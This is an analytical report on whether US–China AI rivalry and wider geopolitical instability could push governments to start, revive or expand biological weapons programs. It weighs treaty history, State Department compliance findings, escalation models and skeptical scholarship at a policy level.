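# Could AI-driven geopolitical instability revive state biological weapons programs?

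## State biological weapons programs and the indirect route from AI

A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism or a toxin, together with the means to spread it, intended for use against people, animals or plants. Governments have built such weapons at various times since the early twentieth century, and nearly every country has now joined a treaty that forbids them. Artificial intelligence (AI) could raise the danger in two ways. The more familiar worry is that an AI system might help someone design or make a pathogen. A less examined possibility is that competition over AI could frighten governments, or upset the military balance between them, and lead some to start, reopen or enlarge biological weapons programs, even if AI gave them no help with the biology.

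In *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (October 2025), Cross and Carus divide a biological weapon into a payload, which is the organism or toxin, and a system for disseminating it. By this definition, a freezer full of a dangerous virus is not yet a weapon, but an effort to build one can still be a state program. The U.S. State Department (2025), in its yearly report on compliance with arms control treaties, defines such a program as a "leadership-approved effort" to acquire, develop, modify, produce or retain biological agents for use or potential use as weapons. That wording would exclude some real cases, such as the SS's offensive biological work, which Cross and Carus say defied Hitler's explicit orders. For the present question, a state program is better defined more broadly, as any organized government effort to develop, produce or hold biological weapons. A renewed program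 is one that a government newly starts, revives after closing it, or substantially expands.

State biological weapons programs have differed enormously in size. Of the about two dozen countries that have organized programs since 1900, most employed fewer than 100 people in them and never possessed an effective weapon. The Soviet program was an anomaly, as it lasted more than six decades, employed tens of thousands of people and seems to have developed effective munitions. As far as anyone knows, only the Soviet Union and the United States could disperse agents on a large scale. According to Cross and Carus, most programs founded since the Second World War belonged to intelligence and security services and were intended for assassination, with targets including dissidents, defectors, journalists and opposition leaders. Rhodesia and South Africa used biological agents covertly against guerrillas.

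A program's contribution to pandemic risk depends more on which agents it works on than on its size. Cross and Carus report that assassins who used biological weapons have invariably chosen toxins, which are poisons made by living things and do not spread from person to person. A security service's laboratory for making such poisons counts as a state program but adds almost nothing to the chance of an engineered pandemic. A government that works on contagious organisms may increase that chance considerably, even with a small staff. Anyone who argues that AI rivalry will produce more programs therefore needs to specify whether they would work on toxins or contagious organisms.

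### What the treaty bans

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It had 186 parties at the end of 2024. Article I prohibits them from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, and it bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. Article II requires the parties to destroy whatever they already hold or divert it to peaceful use. Whether work is legal under the convention depends on its purpose. A laboratory may lawfully keep a dangerous organism to test a vaccine against it, but the same work violates the convention if the government intends to build a weapon. Such work is called dual-use because it can serve both peaceful and military ends, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge.

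The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors to enforce it. The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* attributes the treaty's limited effect to weak institutional support and the lack of a formal verification regime. Instead of inspections, the parties exchange information each year through confidence-building measures, which they established in 1987. Taking part is a political commitment, and many governments don't; the State Department counted just over 110 submissions in 2024. The treaty on chemical weapons has its own agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), but the BWC has no equivalent. In February 2026, European governments reported that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been killed with a neurotoxin from poison dart frogs. Toxins fall under both treaties, and *Breaking (Bad) Biotech* (Giordano, 2026), an essay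 on the BWC, mentions the European report. But when the Washington think tank FDD (2026) called for inspections of suspect Russian facilities, it turned to the OPCW.

### The states under suspicion

The State Department's April 2025 report, which covers 2024, lists four countries in its biological section. The department does not seem to have published a 2026 edition. The 2025 report's wording differs from country to country, and the differences are deliberate enough to keep here.

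| State | Finding of the U.S. State Department | What the state has declared to other treaty parties |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | "Maintains an offensive biological warfare program"; violates Articles I and II | "Nothing new to declare" on biodefense research, year after year |
| North Korea | "Has an offensive BW program"; violates Articles I and II | Nothing relevant to report in 1990; no submission since |
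| Iran | "Has not abandoned its intention" to research and develop agents for offensive purposes; activities raise concerns under Article I | No biodefense program, only "some defensive studies" |
| China | Past activities raise concerns under Article I; too little information to tell whether it eliminated an earlier program, as Article II requires | Submissions every year since 1989, with no mention of any offensive program, past or present |

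The department accuses a government of currently running a program only in the first two entries. It believes Russia absorbed the Soviet program instead of dismantling it, and has kept it going. Its evidence includes costly renovations, still under way in 2024, at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad where Soviet scientists once worked on viral weapons. The department accuses Iran of keeping legitimate research in a condition that would let it produce lethal agents if its leaders gave the order, but does not know whether they have told anyone to preserve that ability. It also concedes that it has difficulty telling Iran's permitted public health work from work that the treaty would forbid. The department assesses that China ran an offensive program from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, and it objects to more recent toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions.

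None of the four admits to any of this, and no government says that it has or wants biological weapons. Russia comes nearest to an admission. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet program and gave assurances that it had ended. Denials carry little information, because a state with a secret program would file the same paperwork as a state without one, and almost every program in history has been secret. Cross and Carus know of only two governments, those of the United States and Egypt, that ever disclosed a biological weapons capability while their programs were active.

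The accusations deserve caution too. They come from one government, which is a rival of all four accused states and is also the source for the declarations in the table. Intelligence services have a poor record on biological weapons. During the Second World War the Allies overestimated the German program and had almost no idea of the extent of the Japanese one, and toward the end of the Cold War American intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet program. Cross and Carus doubt that intelligence services could find conclusive evidence of a small covert program even today, because its research looks like ordinary civilian science.

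Even if the State Department's list is entirely accurate, it is not evidence that AI rivalry drives governments toward biological weapons. The department traces Russia's program to the Soviet one and dates North Korea's capabilities to the 1960s at the latest. The list is a baseline, and a change from it could be evidence, such as a new country, an Iranian order to turn research into production, or an expansion in Russia that officials defended by pointing to a rival's AI. The building work at Sergiyev Posad might be an expansion, but the department does not connect it with AI.

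### Direct and indirect routes

The indirect route from AI to state biological weapons programs can be classed as a second-order risk, meaning an unintended consequence of an earlier effect of AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses "order" as one of seven dimensions for comparing six catastrophic risks. In Chin's example, mass unemployment caused by automation would be a first-order effect, and the political instability that followed would be a second-order one.

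Chin classes the misuse of AI for biological and other weapons of mass destruction as a first-order risk. A malicious actor obtains a capable model or design tool, uses it to help make an agent, and releases the agent. Each step leads directly to the next, and somebody intends the result. Geopolitical risk is the only one of the six risks that Chin classes as second-order. Countries race to develop AI ahead of their rivals, the race heightens tension, and then almost any trigger could turn the tension into war. This can happen without anyone intending it, and later steps can feed back into earlier ones as each side reacts to the other.

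Chin's geopolitical pathway ends in war and does not include biological weapons. The indirect route starts with the same steps but adds one in which a government that feels less safe decides it wants a biological weapon. This added step is an inference from Chin's scheme, not part of it. Chin assigns no probabilities to any of the six risks, so the scheme can't be used to estimate how likely the step is.

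Three hypothetical cases illustrate the difference between the direct and indirect routes. In the first, a small group with no government backing uses an AI tool to help make a pathogen. This is the direct route. In the second, a government concludes that a rival's AI-guided surveillance will soon be able to find its missile submarines, so it orders a covert biological weapons program as insurance. Its scientists use only methods that were available in 1985, but the government would not have ordered the program without AI. This is the purely indirect route. In the third, the same scientists also use AI tools to speed up their work, so AI provides both the motive and some of the means. Mixed cases like this make it hard to divide the risk between the two routes. Removing either the rivalry or the tools might prevent the harm, so the shares of the risk that depend on each can add up to more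 than 100 percent.

The distinction also affects what anyone can do about the danger. A developer can test a model for dangerous biological knowledge and train it to refuse certain requests. Those precautions may block the direct route and can hinder the scientists in the mixed case, but they do not affect a frightened government with a conventional laboratory. Chin similarly concludes that the useful measures against geopolitical risk in general concern relations between states more than the development of AI. Official attention has so far gone mostly to the direct route. The State Department's biological findings mention AI once, in a remark that China could probably use publicly available AI tools to advance work with weapons applications.

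### The rivalry in late 2026

The indirect route would have to start with AI competition, chiefly between the United States and China. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports the judgment of Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, that the United States keeps an advantage in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Access to advanced chips is the most contentious issue. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. If McGuire is right about Chinese expectations, China is not an obvious candidate for the indirect route, since a government that expects to catch up in AI has good reason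 to invest in AI. Governments without that expectation may be likelier candidates, and two countries on the State Department's list, Russia and North Korea, are not contenders for the lead.

The United States and China have meanwhile begun to discuss the dangers. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to a dialogue about AI risks, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese release, carried in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), calls it the China-US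 AI dialogue and also put the next round in November. Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In the less specific Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. The reports from Shenzhen concern the presidents' own meeting, so it is unclear whether officials also held the separate November round of the dialogue. An incident channel could keep an accident with an AI system from growing into a crisis, but it would do less to reassure a government that fears what its rival's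 AI can do when it works as intended.

### Three views

Few authors have traced the whole path from AI rivalry to biological weapons, so each main position relies partly on work about individual steps. One view is that the rivalry could revive state programs, because a government that fears lasting inferiority or the loss of its nuclear deterrent may seek a weapon it can develop in secret. Skeptics, who can draw on Cross and Carus, reply that biological weapons have shown little military value and carry an unusual stigma, and that AI rivalry changes neither. Others would expect rivalry to damage the treaty first, eroding the reporting and cooperation that sustain the BWC before any government had decided that it wanted the weapons.

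## The case that AI rivalry could bring state programs back

Anyone who argues that AI rivalry could revive biological weapons programs has to explain how a lead in computing would end in a decision about pathogens. The explanation has five links:

1. AI widens the military gap between two states, or looks as if it soon will.
2. Leaders of the weaker state fear that the stronger one will coerce or overthrow them.
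3. They stop trusting their existing deterrent, or a war begins.
4. They look for a weapon that is cheap, easy to hide and quick to acquire.
5. They start, revive or expand a biological weapons program.

Writers on AI and military strategy have argued for the first three links. Writers on biological weapons have argued for parts of the last two, mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI. The step connecting these two groups of links, in which a frightened government chooses biological weapons over its other options, is again an inference.

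The third link has two separate triggers. In peacetime, a government may fear a rival's lead so much that it wants insurance years before any attack. AI rivalry may also help cause a war, which may convince a government that it needs whatever weapons it can get. In peacetime, a government has time to build a program, but also to try other remedies. War may weaken its inhibitions, but a government under attack can't wait years for a new laboratory to produce results.

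### Fear of a rival's lead

Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report on using tamper-resistant chips to support AI agreements, that a lead in AI might grow with time. A state with better AI systems can use them to develop still better ones and to speed up its work on other military technology. States that start late may be unable to catch up for as long as this feedback continues. The new technology could also undermine the weapons that protect them, for instance through advanced missile defense or new ways to carry out a counterforce strike, an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used. Aarne and Petrie conclude that states that are militarily powerful today but falling behind in AI may feel pressure to use their strength while they still have it.

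*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this pressure could lead to war. It examines the proposal that the United States should race to build artificial superintelligence, an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. In November 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended something close to this, a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. The case for racing assumes that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage over all the others. According to the paper, this would require a sudden increase in military capability, since rivals could keep pace with gradual gains. The system would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, which rests on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack. Whether AI could do this is a separate technical question.

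If both conditions hold, the assumptions that make the race attractive also make it dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival would have good reason to see the project as a threat to its survival. It might attack data centers and chip factories before the system was finished, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, and gamble that the war would stay limited. Or it might steal the research and the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. If the leading state tightened security to stop the rival from keeping up by theft, it would give the rival more reason to attack.

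Katzke and Futerman see only three ways out of the dilemma: the rival doesn't understand what superintelligence would mean, doesn't know how close the project is to building it, or expects to win the race itself. The third may be true of China today, but hardly of Russia or North Korea.

Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on the assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They take these assumptions from advocates of racing to show that the advocates' case defeats itself. Their evidence about behavior includes a war game in which the states in second place regularly ended up in direct military conflict. War games can show what states might be tempted to do, but the players don't face the real consequences of fighting.

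Katzke and Futerman work through two responses, attack and theft. Neither they nor Aarne and Petrie discuss a turn to biological weapons, and adding one to their scenario raises a timing problem. If AI improves gradually, other states keep rough parity and have less to fear, but if it improves suddenly, the weaker state may have no time to build biological weapons. Peacetime fear therefore produces a program only if leaders expect the sudden improvement years in advance and act on it. That is possible, since advocates of racing state their hopes publicly. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who wants democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

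### A war that AI rivalry helps to cause

The second trigger requires no superintelligence. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, study how civil wars, proxy wars and other smaller conflicts could grow into wars between great powers as AI advances. They treat direct escalation as a product of four factors:

rate of smaller wars × rate of great-power involvement × rate of escalation × (1 − rate of de-escalation)

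The Cold War is the obvious test of this model. None of its dozens of proxy wars became a war between the superpowers, but Kempkey and colleagues argue that the danger was high throughout and that governments managed it, sometimes barely. From 1977 to 1984, for example, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week. If this account is right, avoiding war depended on the model's last factor, how reliably governments defuse dangerous confrontations, and small changes in it matter a great deal. For illustration, if governments went from defusing 99 of every 100 confrontations to defusing 95, the risk of war would rise fivefold, even if confrontations became no more common.

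According to Kempkey and colleagues, de-escalation during the Cold War relied on practiced communication channels, hours to decide, loose ties between patrons and the forces they backed, and a shared understanding of nuclear red lines. AI could weaken each of these. An autonomous weapon might strike a great power's forces by mistake, fabricated video might discredit a genuine message, and faster weapons might leave leaders too little time to check. But AI could also improve early warning and crisis management. Proxies can restrain escalation, because they let a great power pursue limited aims while denying involvement. Russia fought through proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022, and escalation with NATO came when it abandoned this approach and invaded.

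Kempkey and colleagues also model a slower process, in which many small wars raise the background risk without any one of them escalating. They multiply the usual rate of great-power crises, and the share of crises that become wars, by an instability factor. A factor of 1 means that smaller wars make no difference. Testing new technology on battlefields could raise the factor. Ukraine's Avengers system, which uses machine vision to scan drone footage, flags roughly 12,000 Russian targets a week. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, meanwhile, trade battlefield lessons and coordinate procurement. The State Department's biological section covers the same four countries, but the cooperation that Kempkey and colleagues describe concerns drones, components and sanctions evasion.

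Five variables recur across the pathways that Kempkey and colleagues describe: the quality of information, the time leaders have to decide, great powers' perception of threat, the spread of AI capabilities, and the erosion of norms. Norm erosion bears most directly on biological weapons. A government considering a forbidden weapon must weigh the political consequences of being caught, and it may expect milder ones if other governments have been ignoring other prohibitions without penalty. Kempkey and colleagues list sovereignty, the laws of war and the taboo on using nuclear weapons among the norms at risk. Extending their point to the ban on biological weapons is this report's inference.

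They give reasons to think that AI pushes the second trigger in the dangerous direction, but their conclusions can't show how large any of these effects would be. When they call a change "likely", they mean that it will probably go in the stated direction, and they warn readers not to assume that it will be large. They say the increase in risk may be small for proxy wars, and they don't estimate the risk of great-power war.

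In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the American defense analyst Paul Scharre disputes that an AI arms race exists. According to a summary by Kempkey and colleagues, he argues that AI is a general-purpose technology that spreads widely, not a weapon that governments can count. In his view, military spending on AI fell far short of the abnormal growth that marks real arms races, and the competition looked more like an ordinary security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe and arm in turn.

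The spending part of this objection may be out of date, since Kempkey and colleagues report that several states are now spending more on autonomous systems. Even if Scharre is still right that "arms race" is the wrong label, the five links still hold, because a security dilemma can frighten a government just as an arms race can. His point about diffusion is a stronger objection. If AI spreads easily, a weaker state can buy or copy much of what its rival has, and the gap in the first link may never frighten it. Arms races also don't reliably end in war. Kempkey and colleagues find that the danger depends on whether the competitors are already rivals, as the United States and China are, and on whether new weapons favor attack. The war in Ukraine arguably suggests that cheap drones favor defense, which would make a first strike less tempting.

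### Why a government might choose biology

Biological weapons have some attractions for a government that has reached the fourth link and wants a weapon its rival can neither find nor match. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group in Washington, describes biological threats as much easier and cheaper to develop covertly than nuclear weapons, because a state can divert civilian equipment. Nuclear weapons require fissile material, and therefore large facilities and closely regulated supplies. A state can also conceal a biological program beyond the research stage. According to Cross and Carus, countries have rarely kept stockpiles of biological weapons, and large programs relied instead on plants that could produce and fill weapons when needed. If AI-guided surveillance had made missiles easy to track, a government would have an obvious reason to want weapons it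 did not have to produce in advance.

The claim that biological weapons are quick to acquire is weaker. A government can set up a small research unit in months, but most past programs never produced an effective weapon. Leaders who understood this record might still start a program if they wanted an option for later. Leaders who needed a deterrent soon would choose biological weapons only if they were misinformed or already had a program. They would also have to prefer these weapons over sabotage, more missiles and the other responses open to a weaker state.

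*Revolution or Evolution* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), the best available survey of expert opinion, is based on a year of interviews and surveys with specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and was funded by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The experts interviewed widely believed that AI does not fundamentally change most actors' calculations about whether to acquire biological weapons. That finding applies mainly to the direct route, because the study examined AI as a tool for developing weapons. Bajema and Zarka consider intent more decisive than capability, and say that a state's intent depends on political will, strategic calculation and tolerance for risk. A rival's lead in AI could change all three even if AI did not help the state develop weapons.

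They also report that state interest in biological weapons has moved away from Cold War ideas of battlefield use and toward covert, targeted or deniable operations. This is more troublesome for the argument, because programs built for such operations could rely on toxins or on diseases of crops and livestock, and would add little to the risk of a human pandemic.

### Expanding a program instead of founding one

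A government that already has a biological weapons program avoids many of the difficulties of starting one. Bajema and Zarka stress tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists acquire through years of laboratory work and cannot fully write down. A new program has to recruit or train people who have this skill, while an existing program already employs them. An existing program also has secure buildings, suppliers, a cover story and a budget. Its government has already broken the treaty and accepted the risk of exposure, so expanding the program may seem to do little further political harm.

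Existing programs have advocates too. Cross and Carus found that scientific advisers, including Frederick Banting in Canada and Wouter Basson in South Africa, were decisive in creating several programs. Such advisers rarely had a developed military rationale, and some programs were already under way before anyone looked for one. The director of a weapons institute could therefore cite a rival's progress in AI to justify funding he already wanted. Outsiders would struggle to tell that AI was the official justification for the expansion and not its cause.

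While campaigning for reelection in 2012, Vladimir Putin predicted that new kinds of weapons, including some based on "genetic" science, would eclipse nuclear weapons over the next half century. He called them as effective as nuclear weapons but "more 'acceptable' from the political and military perspective". *The Technologies and International Politics of Genetic Warfare* (2021) reports that a construction boom followed at more than two dozen institutes that had belonged to the Soviet biological and chemical weapons establishment. The timing does not prove that the buildings were for weapons. If they were, Russia began expanding years before the current AI rivalry, and further growth at the same sites might be part of that earlier expansion rather than a result of the rivalry.

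Expanding an existing program is easier than starting a new one, but not always easier to hide. Foreign intelligence services already watch known sites, and Cross and Carus note that large military programs leave more visible traces, such as dedicated units, training and exercises, than small ones do. A government that wanted secrecy above all might therefore prefer to set up a small new unit at an unremarkable civilian institute.

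### Writers who expect a biological arms race

Some authors expect governments to compete in biological weapons, but they base this on biological research rather than AI. Cross and Carus, who reject the idea, attribute it to a 2021 article by the political scientist David Malet and to a 2024 chapter by Emma J. Curran and Nir Eyal in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (which they list as "Emma et al."). In Cross and Carus's summary, governments cannot tell whether a rival's dual-use research is peaceful, so they may feel compelled to adopt biological weapons out of fear that the rival is doing so. The rival then has grounds for the same fear.

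Malet and a co-author (2012) had earlier applied this reasoning to the Cold War. The 1972 treaty left defensive research legal, and the superpowers and other states, caught in a security dilemma, intensified their work just as genetic engineering became available. Malet and his co-author drew a lesson from this for American biodefense after the September 11 attacks.

In *How to Avoid a Genetic Arms Race*, an essay for the bioethics institute The Hastings Center, Biberman and Moreno (2024) connect rapid advances in altering genes with the return of great-power conflict and a crumbling international order. The National Interest's *America Must Act To Avoid A Biotechnology Arms Race* similarly argues that rivals who have to guess at the purpose of each other's biotechnology will assume the worst.

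These authors attribute the new danger to what biology can do, or to what governments suspect, and not to AI's effect on the military balance. Their arguments therefore can't establish that AI rivalry would start a program, but they help explain how one program could lead to others. If a government began a program, or merely came under suspicion, its rivals might respond in kind, and hostility over AI would make them quicker to suspect. Malet's work is difficult to use even for this narrower argument, because Cross and Carus also cite his 2021 article for the point that biological weapons are ineffective as a strategic deterrent. If so, a state that lost faith in its nuclear weapons would gain little by turning to biological ones.

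Suspicion about biological weapons could be hard to dispel, as a comparison with the AI race shows. Katzke and Futerman model that race as a trust dilemma. In their example, each state receives 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best by holding back if it trusts the other to do the same, and by racing if it doesn't. They are hopeful because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian uses of AI, so inspectors could verify that nobody had one.

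Governments have no such reassurance about biological work. Cross and Carus cite the political scientist Tristan Volpe, who places biotechnology in an arms control "dead zone", where inspections would have to be costly and highly intrusive and might still miss violations. If governments valued biological weapons at all, the trust dilemma would be harder to escape in biology than in AI.

### A hypothetical case

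A hypothetical state has about 150 nuclear warheads, most of them on missile trucks that move around the countryside. It has no leading AI company. Its hostile neighbor, also a nuclear power, buys AI systems from a great power that leads in AI. The table shows the state going through the five links, one per year.

| Year | What happens | What must be true for the story to continue |
|---|---|---|
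| 1 | The neighbor starts to combine satellite images, drone footage and AI software to track military vehicles | The advantage is large and lasting, and the state cannot buy or copy similar software |
| 2 | The neighbor demands a concession in a border dispute, and the state gives way | Its leaders expect further demands, perhaps for their own removal, and do not believe assurances to the contrary |
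| 3 | Military planners report that the neighbor may soon be able to find and destroy most of the missile trucks | The leaders believe the planners, and think that decoys or extra trucks would come too late or cost too much |
| 4 | A small committee reviews the remaining options and recommends a biological weapon | The committee thinks it can keep the work secret, prefers it to sabotage or an ally's protection, and accepts the danger to its own population |
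| 5 | Thirty scientists begin work inside a vaccine institute | The unit finds competent staff and avoids exposure; to add much to pandemic risk, it must also choose contagious organisms over toxins |

The conditions in the first three rows resemble ordinary military history, with AI in place of some earlier technology. The condition in the fourth row requires much more. A committee would have to explain how a secret weapon could deter anyone or, if it wanted a weapon it could use, how to keep a contagious disease from spreading back across the border. It might never answer either question, since Cross and Carus's account of vague and enthusiastic advisers suggests that some governments started programs without good answers.

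Suppose the border dispute in the second year turns into fighting, and the neighbor's software misidentifies a missile convoy as ordinary artillery and directs an attack on it. The state's leaders might conclude within days that their deterrent was failing. A new biological unit could not help them before the fighting stopped, so they would be more likely to start a program after the war, if they survived and expected another attack.

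The path to a weapons program is shortest if the state's security service already runs a small laboratory for making poisons. The committee could increase the laboratory's budget and order it to begin work on contagious organisms, without having to found a new institution or recruit staff in secret.

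## The case that states would still not want biological weapons

Most governments have never tried to build a biological weapon, and skeptics see little reason why a rival's progress in AI would make them start. Cross and Carus attribute this restraint to two conditions: biological weapons have shown little military or strategic usefulness, and they attract unusually strong condemnation, which governments have written into treaties. They find that recent science has changed neither condition much, and they consider a biological arms race highly unlikely.

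### The historical record

Biological weapons programs have been rare even in dangerous times. Cross and Carus count roughly two dozen countries that have had one since 1900. Seven had programs between the world wars, as tension rose in Europe, and the number active at once peaked at ten in the late 1970s. Even if all four countries on the State Department's list have programs, the total is low by comparison. Only Japan has used biological weapons on a large scale, against China during the Second World War, and the few smaller attacks elsewhere achieved little or nothing. Cross and Carus infer that even the governments that explored these weapons did not find them useful in war.

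Other counts differ. Paxton and Yassif, introducing the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), cite Carus's earlier study of 44 countries that had come under suspicion since 1915. He found that 23 had or probably had a program, 18 probably never did, and three only considered one. Cross (2021), in *Biological Weapons in the ‘Shadow War’*, attributes to Carus a lower count of 15 programs from 1915 to the end of the Cold War, with five to eight active at any time during the Cold War. A peak of ten in the late 1970s doesn't fit that range. The counts may use different definitions of a program, but they suggest that even specialists' totals could be off by several.

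Neither explanation easily accounts for the timing of the peak. It came within about five years of the BWC's entry into force, so the treaty did not bring a prompt decline. And if biological weapons were of so little use, it is unclear why ten governments were funding them at once.

Rare use is also weak evidence that a weapon is useless. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet several consider theirs indispensable. Cross and Carus would reply that nuclear weapons deter because everyone knows about them, while states that own biological weapons have to keep them secret because they are banned.

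### Usefulness or taboo

Cross and Carus think that the low usefulness of biological weapons restrains governments more than condemnation does. Governments readily give up a weapon they don't want, especially if signing a treaty improves their diplomatic standing, so the norm against biological weapons is partly a result of the weapons' low usefulness. Cross and Carus add that the norm has arguably come under increasing challenge without any observed increase in programs. If the norm had been the main restraint, some governments should have responded by starting programs.

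Michelle Bentley, a scholar of international relations at Royal Holloway, University of London, gives the norm much more credit. In *The Biological Weapons Taboo* (2023), she argues that people find biological weapons so disgusting and immoral that governments will not use them. Disease is invisible and works inside the body, so its victims can't run from it, and a contagious disease spreads by itself. In her chapter for the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection, she explains that governments turn this disgust into policy by stigmatizing the weapon as abnormal and then treating it as an exceptional threat, which she calls fetishization.

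Bentley argues partly by elimination. Some analysts regard biological weapons as potent and accessible. If their usefulness is in dispute, she reasons, uselessness cannot explain why governments don't use them, so something else must. This reasoning is incomplete because governments act on their own opinions of a weapon, and may think it useless even if outside analysts disagree.

Bentley's historical evidence is better, but most of it fits both explanations. The archival research in her book, also titled *The Biological Weapons Taboo*, concerns American decisions about the BWC and the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 agreement against using chemical and biological weapons in war. James Leonard, an American ambassador to the United Nations, said that the United States negotiated the BWC to get a norm on the books. His remark shows that American officials wanted a norm, but not that the norm later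 stopped anyone. Bentley also notes that the United States did not restart its own program when Moscow admitted to the Soviet one in the early 1990s. A taboo could explain that decision, but the United States could also have decided that nuclear and conventional weapons were enough.

Cross and Carus's argument has a similar problem. Their observation about the number of programs is evidence against the norm's influence only if the norm has weakened, yet they conclude that international prohibitions "so far remain intact", in which case nobody has seen what governments would do without them. They also concede that the nearly universal secrecy around programs shows that governments take the norm seriously. In his 2021 article, Cross wrote that the weak international response to chemical attacks in Syria had probably encouraged the future development of biological agents, which implies that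 norms have more influence than the 2025 ranking suggests.

A taboo on using biological weapons may also do little to stop governments from preparing them. *Biological Weapons* (2010), a blog post about the article *The Illogic of the Biological Weapons Taboo*, argues that prohibitions on use had grown stronger but efforts to limit capabilities had stalled, so states could keep capabilities that their rivals would find very threatening.

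The evidence does not show which restraint is stronger. *In the Shadow of Anthrax* (Tucker, 2002) treats human revulsion as one of several reasons why armies have rarely used disease as a weapon, which is easier to defend than ranking either restraint above the other. Paxton, in a chapter for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, points out that specialists disagree even on whether biological weapons favor the attacker, and that they lack data on what governments believed.

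The ranking matters because each explanation implies a different danger from AI. If governments avoid biological weapons because they aren't very useful, AI rivalry is dangerous mainly where it makes them look better than the alternatives. If governments avoid them because of the taboo, the rivalry could do harm by weakening prohibitions, even if the military balance stayed the same.

### How governments come to want the weapons

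Cross and Carus define intent as the political will to develop biological weapons and to use them. They think the weapons' perceived usefulness has probably shaped intent most, followed by scientific advisers and bureaucracies, which may matter more than most accounts recognize. Advisers often worked through networks of committees. Top leaders were not always in charge. Mussolini, for example, came to support Italy's program, but the record does not show whether he knew about it at first.

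Threats matter too, whether from abroad or from the internal opponents whom security services targeted. Fear that a foreign enemy had biological weapons led some governments to seek their own, especially before the BWC came into force. According to Cross and Carus, a government also has to consider diplomatic relations, the political consequences of breaking the norm against these weapons, and what else it could buy with the money.

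Intent can therefore change with a new government, a new strategy, public exposure or a new sense of danger. Cross and Carus use this point to criticize intelligence analysts, who often assume that a government that once wanted biological weapons must still want them. Likewise, a government that has had no interest in them might not stay uninterested if AI changes its security.

### Assassination and sabotage

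Cross and Carus think biological weapons still have some uses. Because the ban makes open possession so damaging for a government, they expect governments to value the weapons mainly for attacks that nobody can trace, such as assassinations. Weapons kept secret are little use for public threats. They also expect sabotage short of open war, such as attacks on an enemy's crops, livestock or infrastructure, combined with cyberattacks and disinformation. Cross, a former American intelligence official responsible for biological weapons analysis, suggested in 2021 that special forces might use biological weapons against enemy leaders, command posts, ports and airfields just before a war.

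Cross and Carus consider the deliberate release of a pandemic pathogen improbable. They infer that COVID-19 probably made governments even less willing to release a contagious disease, because it spread unpredictably and did political, economic and social damage around the world. They argue that such a release would be in nobody's interest, except perhaps that of an apocalyptic group. They cite Curran and Eyal among those who fear an arms race, but in the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection Curran and Eyal also argue that pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential are too uncontrollable to serve as weapons or deterrents.

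Bentley thinks the COVID-19 pandemic strengthened the taboo by showing what a biological attack could look like. In an essay that Cross disputes, Buccina, George and Weber argue instead that the inadequate American response could make biological weapons more appealing to America's adversaries. The pandemic showed both that a pandemic cannot be aimed and that powerful countries are vulnerable to one. None of these writers has evidence of which lesson any government took.

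If Cross and Carus are right about deliberate release, a new program would add much less to pandemic risk than one might expect. It could still add some, because a government might keep contagious organisms as an option it never expected to use, and a laboratory accident could release them.

### Technological determinism and fear

Cross and Carus argue mainly against technological determinism, the belief that a technology will be adopted regardless of politics, budgets and institutions. They say that biological knowledge has spread quickly around the world while the number of biological weapons programs has not risen. They conclude that greater capability is not leading governments to want these weapons, contrary to predictions that advances in biology, helped by AI, will create demand by making the weapons easier to build or more effective.

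This answer leaves the indirect route open, because that route does not depend on better biology. Cross and Carus themselves include the security environment among the factors governments weigh. They attribute the few large military programs (those of the Soviet Union and later Russia, the United States, China and North Korea) mainly to internal politics, bureaucracy and perceptions of threat.

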